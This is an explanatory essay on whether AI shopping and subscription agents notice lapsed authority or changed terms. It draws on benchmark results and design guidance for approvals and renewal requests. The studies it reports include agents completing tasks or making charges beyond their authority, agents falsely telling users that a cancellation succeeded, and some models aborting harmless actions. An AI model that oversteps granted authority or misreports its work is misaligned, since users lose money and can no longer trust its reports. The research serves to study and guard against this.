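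Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for the AI tools Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval didn't cover what the software went on to do. In five, something changed between the approval and the action. In one, the tool would run an approved script even after somebody had rewritten it. None of the 17 involved a purchase, and 13 concerned OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is. But software can't safely rely on the model to check whether an approval still applies, since the five models that Santos-Grueiro tested mostly carried on after a change that nobody pointed out.

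Premises can also be too broad. In one test, an approval depended on the version number of a whole record, and the system refused harmless actions because somebody had edited an unrelated field. In another, Santos-Grueiro tied approvals only to the relevant facts, and all nine harmless actions that a broader check had refused went through. An agent that treats the entire terms of service as one premise would stop the storage renewal if the seller corrected a typo.

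### Facts that nobody declared

These methods all check only what somebody has written down. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee does not cover facts the policy omits. Wang and colleagues guarantee authorization under the developer's specification, but not that the specification covers every real consequence. AP2 tests only the limits in the mandate, and Anumati compares only the clauses the seller chose to list.

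Suppose a user picked the storage plan because it was the only one with an app for their old Linux laptop, but never told the agent this. The seller then drops the app. The price, space, ads and contract stay the same, so every check passes, and the agent renews a plan that the user can no longer use on that laptop.

Users can't be expected to list everything they rely on, since they often notice a feature only when it disappears. The agent can fill in part of the list by treating the main promises on the sales page as premises by default, adding anything the user mentioned when choosing the plan, and learning from use. If the user opens the files from the Linux app every week, for example, the agent has good reason to add that app to the list. But each extra premise is another possible reason to interrupt the user, and a list of fifty would lead to many unnecessary questions.

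A language model could also compare the full saved terms with the current ones and look for differences that no premise covers. It would catch some of them, but not reliably. Kadaboina warns that two runs of a model on the same policy can produce different readings. It therefore seems safest to let the model's reading add reasons to stop but never remove any. If a declared premise fails, ordinary code holds the payment back, and the model can't override that by judging the change unimportant.

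## Whether AI agents notice that authority has lapsed

When a seller changes something that nobody listed as a premise, the user depends on the language model behind the agent to catch it. Suppose the agent pays $16 for the storage plan. It may never have opened the seller's email, or it may have read the email and decided that the extra $6 was too little to matter. It may also have concluded that the user would object, but paid anyway because its task was to renew the plan. The bank statement looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. An agent that missed the change needs better information, one that misjudged it needs to know more about its user, and one that paid despite expecting the user to object needs software that blocks the payment.

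Scoring only the end result can miss all of these failures, as it would have missed the stale approvals in ClosureBench. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark and withdrew the agent's permission just before the agent changed anything. Four of the five models went ahead in every run, and that benchmark's official scorer gave all 12 of those runs full marks.

### When nothing signals the change

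A larger study by Santos-Grueiro comes closest to separating noticing from acting. Agents carried out 18 short tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a test service. Their instructions allowed that change only while the owner's approval and the conditions behind it still held, so they didn't have to work out the rule themselves. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The agent then got no signal, a factual notice with the result of its last step, or a tool for looking up the current status. Each task was tested with two different changes by the owner, so each model had 36 runs in each of these three setups.

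This table gives the runs in which the agent finished the task without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
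| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's API refused some of its runs under a cybersecurity rule.

The "no signal" column makes the agents look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, an ordinary check of the record would have revealed it, but GPT still finished 8 of the 14 without authority, Sonnet finished 9, and Gemma finished 13.

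Sonnet's results show the difference between noticing and acting most clearly. When it received a notice, it never finished a task without authority, so it could follow the rule. But it gained little from the status tool because it seldom used it. It didn't check after the change in 24 runs, enough to account for its 22 unauthorized completions, while GPT checked in all but two runs. Sonnet's small improvement is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for its results with no signal (68% to 92%) and with the tool (45% to 75%) overlap.

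GPT's habit of checking didn't carry over to another kind of work. Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix bugs in a software library and publish the result, with instructions that named a command for checking whether they still had approval. In 12 runs on a service that enforced approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet lost it without notice, and none of them ran the command before trying to publish. In 12 more runs, the service didn't check approval, and the agents published unauthorized code in all 12, though the code passed its tests every time.

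This suggests that giving an agent access to a subscription's account page isn't enough for it to notice changed terms. If ordinary software compares the terms before each renewal and shows the model any difference, the model gets something close to the notice in the study.

A notice also has to arrive in time. Of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions in the notice condition, 12 happened because it sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it.

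*SudoBench* (2026) audits four systems that connect models to chat channels and tools, and finds that they leave the model to decide what is authorized without giving it the information it needs. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the action items in a memo. The right response depends on whether the memo's author is authenticated, but without that information the model can't tell a genuine memo from an intruder's. Similarly, without a record of the approval, an agent can't tell a $12 storage charge that the user approved last week from one that nobody approved.

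### Late fees and edited documents

A seller can also show a change where the agent is unlikely to look. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on *drip pricing*, in which part of the price appears only later in the purchase. Search results gave the true price of a product's basic version, but the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in all 60 runs without sales tactics, and in 50 when drip pricing was the only tactic. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 runs, each time buying the drip-priced product.

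Li and colleagues also found 23 runs in which an agent had already found the best product but rejected it because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact. The most common mistake was to confuse the list price with the amount due. In most of the settings where this happened, the same model got the same task right on another attempt, so the models could do the task but not reliably. If the storage plan stays at $10 and a $1.50 service fee appears on the last page, an agent could easily compare $10 with $10 and find no change, so it is safer to have code read the final total.

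Comparing two versions of a contract should be easier, at least when the seller makes small edits. *VersionRAG* (2025) tests whether models can answer questions about successive versions of documents, including British laws. In one example, only 4 of 351 lines differ between two versions. An ordinary text-comparison program would find those lines at once, so there is little reason to use a model for that step. The laws also include notes recording their amendments, which an agent can't expect in a storage company's terms.

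An incomplete record of changes can be worse than none. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave models answers that cited internet standards and asked whether the cited documents were still in force. With a correct list of replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then removed 24 replacements from the list:

| Model | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete list |
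|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The models could usually tell from the texts that a document was out of date, but they relied on the official list over their own reading. A seller's "what's new" page is the same kind of list, and an agent that reads it first may stop looking and miss a change the page leaves out.

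Warning the models that the list was incomplete, or presenting it as an unverified note, restored most of the lost detections for every model except Gemma. Either change also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. For a subscription, a false alarm could lead the agent to ask an unnecessary question.

### Deciding whether a change matters

There is much less evidence on whether models can judge how important a change is. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests how well models find faults planted in contracts. Under its guidance, a contradiction should be material, meaning that it affects substantive rights, obligations or money. Using both "Effective Date" and "Commencement Date" for the same day doesn't count.

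That standard would suit a subscription agent, but *Better Call CLAUSE* tests whether a contract contradicts itself or the law, not whether it has become worse for the customer. Under the same guidance, replacing a promise to comply with employment laws with a promise of "reasonable efforts" to comply is not a clear violation. A storage company could similarly change "we keep three copies of every file" to "we make reasonable efforts to keep copies". This might be the one change a customer would leave over, but a model could do well on the test and still miss it, because the new sentence is lawful and contradicts nothing.

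Models can also assume priorities that the user never stated. In one experiment, Li and colleagues asked for a product that was best on two qualities, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, and changed only the order in which the request named them. Of the products it inspected, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the one that was best on the first-named quality in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Its explanations described the first quality as the user's priority, though the user had not ranked the two. If a user asks for "a cheap plan with no ads", an agent that reasons this way might choose a plan with ads because it is cheaper.

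A model can err in the other direction by treating everything as a reason to stop. Santos-Grueiro ran a simpler study in which the model saw a validation result and had to commit to an action or abort it, with no chance to check further. When the result flagged a problem, GPT committed in only 4 of 215 cases and Sonnet in none. But GPT also aborted all 54 harmless cases, and Sonnet aborted 32 of them. GPT said that it wanted to check again, which the setup didn't allow, so it might do better with a real account page to consult. (Qwen committed in 207 of the 215 flagged cases, which is a failure to act on a warning it had in front of it.)

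### Knowing that something changed and acting on it

A model that recognizes a fact is out of date may still rely on it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked directly whether the old fact still held, posed questions that took it for granted, and requested everyday help, such as a commuting plan, that depended on the new situation.

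The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lived, it recognized the change 92% of the time if asked directly and adapted its everyday help 71% of the time, but it rejected only 30% of the questions that assumed the old fact was still true. When the change affected the old fact indirectly, as with the broken leg, these three figures fell to 69%, 55% and 14%.

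Standing instructions resemble questions that take an outdated fact for granted. "Renew my ad-free plan" assumes that the plan still has no ads. If the user asked, an agent might correctly say that the plan now has ads, yet still renew it when the instruction came due.

Dates seem to help. In Liu's *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), agents had a short, dated list of a user's preferences. When the list also included an older entry that conflicted with the current one, agents broke the current requirement in 21% of runs, barely more than the 19% without it. Chao and colleagues instead left the conflict unstated in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments). An agent that stores "ad-free, $10, confirmed March 3" therefore has a better chance of noticing that the terms have changed than one that has to reconstruct them from old chats.

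Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that determines which older memories still hold whenever new information arrives. It raised the score of GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, from 8.7% to 68%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and from questions worded as if the old fact were still true. The system still got only 32% to 43% right on requests for everyday help.

Such a system could cause a new problem for renewals. If it replaces "the plan costs $10" with "the plan costs $12", its memory is accurate but no longer includes the old price needed for comparison. *PACMI* (2026) describes a design that fits standing authority better because it tracks which memories depend on one another and keeps outdated ones as historical records. Wang and colleagues' graph tracks similar dependencies between permissions.

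### Questions agents should have asked

Liu's main experiment measures whether agents ask the user when the user's rules require it. An agent books or buys something for a simulated user in one of 16 settings, such as flights, phone plans or gym memberships. It has a budget, a list of preferences, and instructions about which personal details to ask about before sharing. In about a fifth of the 192 situations, it also has to get approval for any charge above a set amount. Each situation is run once as a control and in nine variants that each change one thing, such as adding a countdown timer or an extra form field.

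Liu counted a question as necessary if the user's preference was unsettled, the agent had to share a detail the user wanted to control, or the charge needed approval. Across 17 open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, agents asked between 6% and 82% of the necessary questions. They also made charges beyond their authority, meaning over the budget or above the approval limit without approval, in 1% to 19% of runs. A selection shows how widely they varied:

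| Agent | Necessary questions asked | Unnecessary questions per task | Runs with a charge beyond authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 0.03 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 0.17 | 1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66% | 2.44 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43% | 0.18 | 6% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 42% | 0.29 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6% | 1.45 | 14% |
| Simple program that follows every rule | 100% | 0.00 | 0% |
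| Simple program that never asks | 0% | 0.00 | 18% |

Granite overstepped its authority about as often as a program that never asks anything. A low rate of unauthorized charges isn't always a good sign, because an agent that fails to buy anything can't overspend. OLMo 3.1 32B made unauthorized charges in only 4% of runs, but it chose the right option in only 13%.

The more reliable models asked fewer unnecessary questions, partly because the smallest models got stuck and repeated themselves. When Liu left those models out, the pattern was weaker but still held. This is encouraging for users who worry that a careful agent will ask them too many questions.

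In many of the failures, the agent skipped a question whose answer seemed obvious. In 22% of the control runs, agents sent a personal detail without consulting the user, who had asked to be consulted first. Almost all of these breaches involved a detail the service needed, so the user would have agreed. When the user's notes said that a preference was undecided and told the agent to ask before booking, agents asked only 46% of the time. An agent with these habits would probably pay a $12 renewal without asking, assuming the user would say yes.

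Liu tested only open-weight models, mostly with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the strongest agents may do better than these figures. But more reasoning may not fix the problem. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports 6,864 runs on 286 tasks, with four models at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of tasks, and more reasoning made no consistent difference. Ordinary pressures in the situation led to more overstepping than malicious instructions did.

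In the shopping tests, by contrast, more reasoning helped a great deal. With all the sales tactics switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low effort and 90% at high effort. Extra reasoning may help an agent find the right price more than it helps the agent stay within its permission, but the tasks are too different to be sure.

### Offers to stay

An agent with authority only to cancel has no authority to accept a retention offer, such as half price for six months or a one-month pause after which the charges resume.

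Liu ran 17 models through a cancellation process with a warning about lost benefits, an offer, a pause button and an exit survey. In half of the runs, the user's standing instructions ruled out offers and pauses, and none of those 1,343 runs ended with the agent accepting one. In the other 1,343 runs, the instructions left out that rule, but the request was still "Please cancel my [service]." Agents accepted an offer in 58 of these runs and a pause in 110.

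Four models accounted for all 168 cases. The smallest Gemma 4 model accepted another deal every time and Nemotron 3.5 30B did so in 84% of its runs, while 13 models never did. So most of these models treated an instruction to cancel as a refusal of other deals, and a few needed the user to refuse them explicitly. This is some of the most useful evidence on standing authority because it shows how models act when the user hasn't stated a limit that most people would consider implied.

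False reports may be a bigger problem for users. The agent failed to cancel in 440 of the obstructed runs, and in 184 of those it told the user it had succeeded. Three models (Qwen3.5-0.8B, Qwen3.5-2B and OLMo 3.1 32B) made 153 of these false reports, and nine models cancelled successfully every time. A user who gets a false report is worse off than one whose agent did nothing, because they have no reason to look for the next charge. An agent should confirm a cancellation from the account page or the seller's email, and software can check that it has done so.

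### Prompts, filters and training

More detailed instructions reduced unauthorized charges but did not eliminate them. Liu gave two models a checklist of everything the test measured, including whether a charge was within the agent's authority. For Gemma 4 26B, overall success rose by 9 percentage points and unauthorized charges fell from 8% to 4% of runs. For Qwen3.5-9B, success rose by 5 points and unauthorized charges fell from 15% to 11%. Telling the agents to ask when unsure had no statistically significant effect on success.

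A filter that hid promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields raised success by 5 and 4 points. It greatly reduced the sharing of unneeded personal details but left unauthorized charges unchanged, at 8% and 15%. That makes sense, since the user sets the spending limit and filtering the seller's page won't make an agent stay within it.

Li and colleagues got much larger gains by changing the agent's procedure. Before browsing, the agent wrote down the user's requirements and kept them fixed. Before buying, it could call a verification tool to check whether missing or conflicting facts might still change its choice. GPT-5.6 Terra made the best purchase 66.7% of the time with this procedure, up from 11.7%. Putting the same advice in a prompt raised the rate only to 30%. In a harder test with over 2,000 products, the verification tool accounted for most of the improvement. The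 procedure took 2.6 times as long, which matters little for a monthly renewal. Nobody seems to have tested it on renewals, but the fixed requirements are similar to baseline terms, and checking for unresolved facts before paying would suit a renewal well.

Training can help too. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained small models to keep a user's private information from the other side of a deal and to ignore manipulative evidence, such as invented endorsements or false urgency. The training rewarded models for choosing the option that the honest evidence supported. Marin 8B went from 51.6% correct decisions to 80.5%. Qwen3-4B rose from 53.7% to 65.7%, less than the 73.2% it reached with only a prompt about loyalty. Training Qwen3-4B on mathematics instead made it worse at resisting manipulation, so improving a model's general ability doesn't seem to make it more loyal.

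Such training might help an agent recognize when an email presents a 60% price increase as an upgrade. But it didn't cover lapsed permission, so an agent could resist every sales tactic and still act on an instruction from three years ago. To train for lapsed authority, a developer would also need examples in which the authority still holds. Otherwise the model could learn to stop every time, as GPT did with the 54 harmless cases.

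### A renewal that drifts for months

The closest thing to a test of changed renewal terms is a household-bills task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026). The agent compares a card statement with the household's bills and subscription terms, disputes wrong charges and cancels two plans the household no longer wants. When it first reads one plan's terms, it learns that a price increase takes effect a month later than originally stated, which makes one charge wrong. The agent has to notice this change and act on it, but the task is about whether the seller charged too early, not whether the user ever agreed to the higher price.

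In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), agents had to take out a newspaper subscription and could choose the tier, with no limit set by the user. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the most expensive digital tier in 20 of the 27 runs in which it subscribed, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually picked the cheapest. In another task, the three models tested recommended keeping or renewing a subscription in 27 of 30 runs. Developers have long since replaced these models, but the difference between them suggests that when a user sets no limit, how much they pay can depend on which model they use.

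No published study appears to test the central case, in which a renewal's terms change gradually over several months and the user never set an explicit limit. In the studies of lapsed approval, researchers changed something within a single task and told the agent the rule. Liu scored agents only against instructions they were given, and notes that this doesn't show whether they would infer limits unprompted.

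A suitable test could give an agent the instruction "keep my storage renewed" and a sales page offering an ad-free plan at $10. Over 18 simulated months, the price might rise to $11, $12 and then $13.50, with ads introduced between increases. Notices of these changes would be mixed in with ordinary mail. Half of the runs should contain only harmless changes, such as a new plan name, so that an agent couldn't do well by always stopping. The researchers would need to log what the agent read, concluded and paid.

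The hardest part would be deciding when the agent should have stopped, because there would be no stated limit to check against. Liu used a simulated user whose wishes the researcher had written. In a drift test, it would be better to ask real subscribers, before each payment, whether they would want to hear about the change. They would disagree, so each agent should be scored against the answers of the person it was working for.

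## What the agent should do once it finds a material change

Suppose an agent learns on March 1 that the price of the storage plan will rise from $10 to $16 a month on April 1, and it doubts that the user would agree to the increase. It has a month to act and five possible responses.

| Response | What the agent does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Renew and report | It lets the $16 charge go through and tells the user. | The user pays for a month they didn't want. |
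| Pause and ask | It asks the user before April 1 and waits for the answer. | The user may not answer in time. |
| Renew for the shortest term | It takes one more month and no longer commitment. | The user still pays the new price once. |
| Let the plan lapse | It makes no further payment, and the plan runs out. | The user may lose the files. |
| Cancel | It tells the seller to end the plan. | The user may lose the files, and perhaps the chance to return on the old terms. |

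The effect of waiting depends on who starts the payment. If the agent has to pay each month, the plan lapses while the agent waits for an answer, but if the seller charges a stored card, the plan renews at $16 unless somebody cancels or switches off automatic renewal. The agent should therefore know, before it asks, what will happen if no answer comes.

### Losing permission to renew is not permission to cancel

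An agent that is no longer authorized to pay $16 is not automatically authorized to cancel the plan. Agency law judges authority one act at a time, so the agent would need a reasonable belief that the user wants the plan cancelled. A user who would refuse to pay $16 might prefer a smaller plan, or want a weekend to move 700 GB of photographs before cancelling. Some Microsoft subscribers presumably objected to the price with Copilot but still wanted Word.

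OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires a model to stay within the scope it agreed with the user, even when going beyond it looks better for the user. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read. OpenAI wants the assistant to show the user the list first, because a mistake could be hard to undo. A model has even more reason to check before it ends a paid plan that the user asked it to keep.

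With automatic billing, an agent that won't cancel on its own lets the seller take money the user never agreed to pay, so it should ask the user early. The user can also authorize cancellation in advance by saying "cancel if it goes above $15". Without such an instruction, the agent lacks the authority to cancel, but it can still look for alternatives. Microsoft showed its cheaper plan only to people who had started to cancel, so an agent could open the cancellation pages to read the offers, as long as it stops before any button that ends the plan.

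### What a lapse costs

A lapse in a streaming plan is a small problem. The user misses an evening's viewing and can rejoin in a few minutes, though perhaps at a higher price if the seller had kept existing customers on an older, lower price.

Home insurance is different because nobody can buy cover for a fire that has already happened. A domain name, the web address registered for a year or more at a time, can also be hard to get back. Once the registration and any grace period have ended, somebody else can take the name, and the owner's website and email stop working. An increase in the annual fee from $15 to $20 is 33%, which would trigger a 25% limit, but a small business would lose far more than $5 if its address disappeared.

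The agent can therefore use the size of the increase to decide whether to ask the user, but not to decide what to do if the user doesn't answer. It can usually let a streaming plan lapse. For insurance or a domain, it is usually better to renew for the shortest term the seller offers.

An agent can lose authority to renew the user's home insurance for another year at the new premium and still reasonably believe that the user wants the house insured next week. Its authority has then narrowed to arranging a short extension. This argument is much weaker if the user has set a firm limit on the premium.

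### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple calculation can help the agent decide whether to ask. Let *p* be the chance that the user would refuse the new terms, *L* the loss if the agent renews anyway, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask when

p × L > c

If the agent renews without asking, the average loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks and the user answers, the only loss is *c*, because the agent then does what the user wants.

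| Change | p | L | p × L | c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage goes from $10 to $11 | 5% | $5.50 | $0.28 | $1 | No |
| Storage goes from $10 to $16 | 40% | $33 | $13.20 | $1 | Yes |
| Storage stays at $10 and gains ads | 30% | $16.50 | $4.95 | $1 | Yes |
| Home insurance goes from $1,200 to $1,500 a year | 40% | $300 | $120 | $5 | Yes |

These numbers are assumptions, except for the 40% and the period used for the storage losses. The 40% comes from the earlier example of a hundred subscribers. The storage losses cover about five and a half months because that is how often the average subscriber in the card study made a real decision. For the price increase, *L* includes only the extra $6 a month because the user was content to pay the first $10. If the user no longer wants the storage at all, the loss is the whole $16 a month and the case for asking is stronger. For the ads, *L*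 is based on the user being willing to pay $3 a month to avoid them. The interruption costs allow two minutes for storage and ten for insurance, at $30 an hour.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that use a more general form of this rule. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it considers the possible answers and works out how much, on average, knowing the answer would improve its best choice. It asks the most valuable question if the gain outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise it acts.

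If the agent can only accept or refuse, and the user's answer would settle which to do, the gain from asking is the smaller of *p* × *L* and (1 − *p*) × *M*, where *M* is the loss from failing to renew a plan the user wanted. The simple rule is therefore right for an agent that would otherwise renew. An agent that would otherwise let the plan lapse should compare (1 − *p*) × *M* with the burden of asking.

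Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, but not on renewals. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand and the method needed no tuning. It did less well when the penalty for asking a question was high. On one set of guessing and diagnosis tasks with five penalty levels, it was beaten at the two highest, and at the highest an agent that never asked anything did better. The method may therefore work poorly for users who hate interruptions. The agent's probabilities also come from the language model, and they were less accurate for diagnosis than for guessing animals.

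The calculation is useful only where the user's instructions leave room for judgment, because it can't create permission. If a user has said "never pay more than $10" and the price rises to $10.10, the expected loss from paying is about 50 cents, even if the user is 90% likely to refuse. That is less than the cost of asking, but the agent still shouldn't pay, because the user has ruled the payment out.

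It can also let many small increases through. If thirty subscriptions each go up by $1 a month, then by the figures above none of the increases justifies a question, but together they add $30 to the user's monthly bill. One message about all thirty takes little more of the user's time than a message about one. The agent should therefore add up the changes across plans.

### When nobody answers

The rule above assumes that the user replies, as the method of Dong and colleagues does. In practice, the user may be on a plane or may ignore the message. Let *r* be the chance of a reply in time and *D* the average loss if there is none. Asking beats renewing without a question when

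p × L > c + (1 − r) × D

*D* depends on what the agent does if it gets no reply. The next table assumes a 70% chance of a reply and otherwise uses the same figures as before.

| Policy | Storage at $16 | Insurance at $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew without asking | $13.20 | $120 |
| Ask, and renew as usual if there is no reply | $4.96 | $41 |
| Ask, and renew for one month if there is no reply | $1.72 | $8 |
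| Ask, and let it lapse if there is no reply | $2.50 or $91 | $605 |

For storage, renewing "as usual" means the agent never raises the matter again. Under the one-month policy, it asks again before the next payment. The table leaves out the cost of that second question.

The lapse row has two figures for storage because the result depends on how long the seller keeps the files and how much the user values them. If the seller keeps them for sixty days, a lapse might cost the user $5 in trouble, and asking with a lapse as the fallback costs $2.50 on average. If the seller deletes them at once and the user values them at $300, the average cost is $91, which is worse than renewing without asking. With a 95% chance of a reply, it is still $16. An agent should find out how long the seller keeps files before it lets a storage plan lapse.

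The cost of an insurance lapse is harder to estimate. Insurers generally set premiums above the claims they expect to pay, so a calculation based only on average dollars would suggest that nobody should buy insurance. The estimate therefore has to reflect how badly this user wants to avoid an uninsured fire. The table assumes $2,000, but the short renewal is better for anyone who would find a lapse worse than losing $10, the average loss from one unwanted month at the new premium. If the insurer sells only annual policies, the threshold is $120, and the agent should check whether the user could cancel partway through for a refund.

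The easiest way to make a reply more likely is to ask early. If the agent asks on the day the notice arrives, it may have a month to send reminders, rather than the two days it would have if it waited until March 30. If the agent renews for a month because nobody answered, the baseline stays at $10, and the agent has to ask again.

### What the request should contain

A good request gives the user everything needed to decide without opening the seller's site. For the storage plan, the agent might write:

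> You asked me to "keep my storage renewed" when it cost $10 a month with no ads. From April 1 it will cost $16 a month, which is 60%, or $72 a year, more than the price you approved. Nothing else has changed. The same seller has a plan with half the space for $9, and another company offers the same space for $11. If I don't hear from you by March 27, I'll renew for one month at $16 and ask again.

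The message includes the old price because people forget it, as most of the home insurance customers had. It lists alternatives because the user has options besides paying $16 or going without. The deadline is a few days before the charge because some sellers stop accepting cancellations before the renewal date. In the last sentence, the agent may promise to renew only if it still has authority for a one-month extension. If the user set a firm $10 ceiling, the agent should instead state what the seller will do.

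The agent should let the user answer with more than yes or no. An answer like "Fine, up to $18" gives the agent a new limit, so it doesn't have to ask again next year.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how to design such messages. In the study, 80 volunteers approved or refused actions that an AI agent proposed. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but the agent had built the attachment from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name looked fine, so a reviewer could spot the problem only by connecting the attachment with earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made twelve decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's rules.

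| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same with exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The fall from 55.0% to 24.2% is large, but it combines the effect of more information with the effect of better arrangement. Only the comparison between the last two screens isolates the effect of arrangement, because both contain the same facts, and that comparison was inconclusive. After adjustment, the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. So the experiment gives good reason to show people the original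 rule and the relevant history, but only weak reason to prefer one layout over the other.

The new screen followed four principles that suit a renewal request. It quoted the user's original instruction, named the exact action, stated the combined result of everything so far, and linked each claim to a record the user could open. For the storage plan, the combined result is the 60% increase since the user last agreed, and the record is the agent's saved copy of the old page.

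These numbers call for caution because each screen had only twenty users, the analysis was not preregistered, and half of the requests were malicious. A person who gets one bad request in fifty may start approving everything. The safest-looking screen also led people to refuse legitimate actions slightly more often, and they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones. An approval is therefore much better evidence of agreement than silence, but it can still be a mistake.

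Hossain and colleagues also tested a software gate that blocked an action when a monitor found a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. One agent carried out unauthorized actions in 52 of 120 malicious runs without the gate and in 6 with it. The number of harmless tasks the agent finished fell from 104 to 100 with the gate. This supports having code enforce explicit limits, so that the user only has to answer questions that require judgment.

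### Ceilings and approvals that last

People who use agents complain about costs they can't see and about being asked questions they have already answered. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Only 35.3% of the posts about what the agent consumed and billed described the user's concern as satisfied, the lowest share for any part of the system.

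Ma and colleagues recommend a ceiling the agent can't exceed, because an alert arrives after the money has gone. One user had set up an alert for heavy use and still couldn't keep consumption down. Another user asked how to stop the agent from continuing "to request permissions to do things I am asking it to do", and a third never saw the approval requests because they appeared on a machine with no screen. For these problems, the researchers recommend approvals that stay in force within the scope the user granted, and requests that arrive through the channel the user already uses to talk to the agent.

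The researchers based these proposals on the posts and did not survey users about what they wanted. The costs were mostly for running the agent, such as one user's 48 automatic checks a day, rather than for subscriptions. Still, both proposals fit renewals. An approval of $16 should cover every later $16 payment until the terms change again. Asking about the same $16 every month is unnecessary, and the more reliable models in SovereignPA-Bench tended to avoid unnecessary questions.

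The opposite design, in which people see the result only at the end, was also unpopular. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents through tasks with many steps. A model chose when the agent should stop for confirmation, weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. Compared with a single check at the end, this cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. A renewal has fewer steps to redo, so the result doesn't show how often a subscription agent should check in. But an unwanted plan costs more the longer nobody reviews it, which is a reason to schedule an occasional review, perhaps once a year, even if the agent has found no change.

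### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's rules for agents call for something like a written mandate. The user and the model should agree on which goals the model may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI suggests recording this in fields such as a maximum cost and a latest time, with free text for anything else. It counts spending as a side effect, which the model should keep small and, where possible, reversible. It also warns that asking people to confirm too many trivial actions can teach them to approve everything. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date these rules to September 2025, and the main changes listed for the August 2026 version concern other subjects.

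Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When it expires, the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. This is a sensible safeguard for a one-off task, but if the agent is managing a plan that renews automatically, the seller keeps charging the card after the agent stops, and nobody is watching the terms. The agent should therefore ask for a new scope before the old one expires.

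Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), the document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, tells the model to read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. For example, if a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, an agent that finds a price increase should report it without assuming that the agent may cancel the plan.

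Askell and colleagues write that Claude should treat instructions in an email as information, not as commands, so "no action needed" in a seller's renewal email doesn't settle what the agent should do. They also write that being unhelpful is never trivially safe, which is a reason not to let home insurance lapse just because doing nothing seems cautious.

The two approaches could lead to different results if the user can't be reached. Suppose the user set a $1,200 limit on home insurance two years ago, the premium is now $1,500, and the policy ends tonight. OpenAI's rule forbids the model to exceed the agreed limit, even to protect the user. Anthropic's guidance on reading requests leaves more room to argue that the user meant the limit for ordinary renewals and would want a month's cover. But it also tells Claude to respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life, and a user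 who meant the limit strictly would have good reason to complain. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

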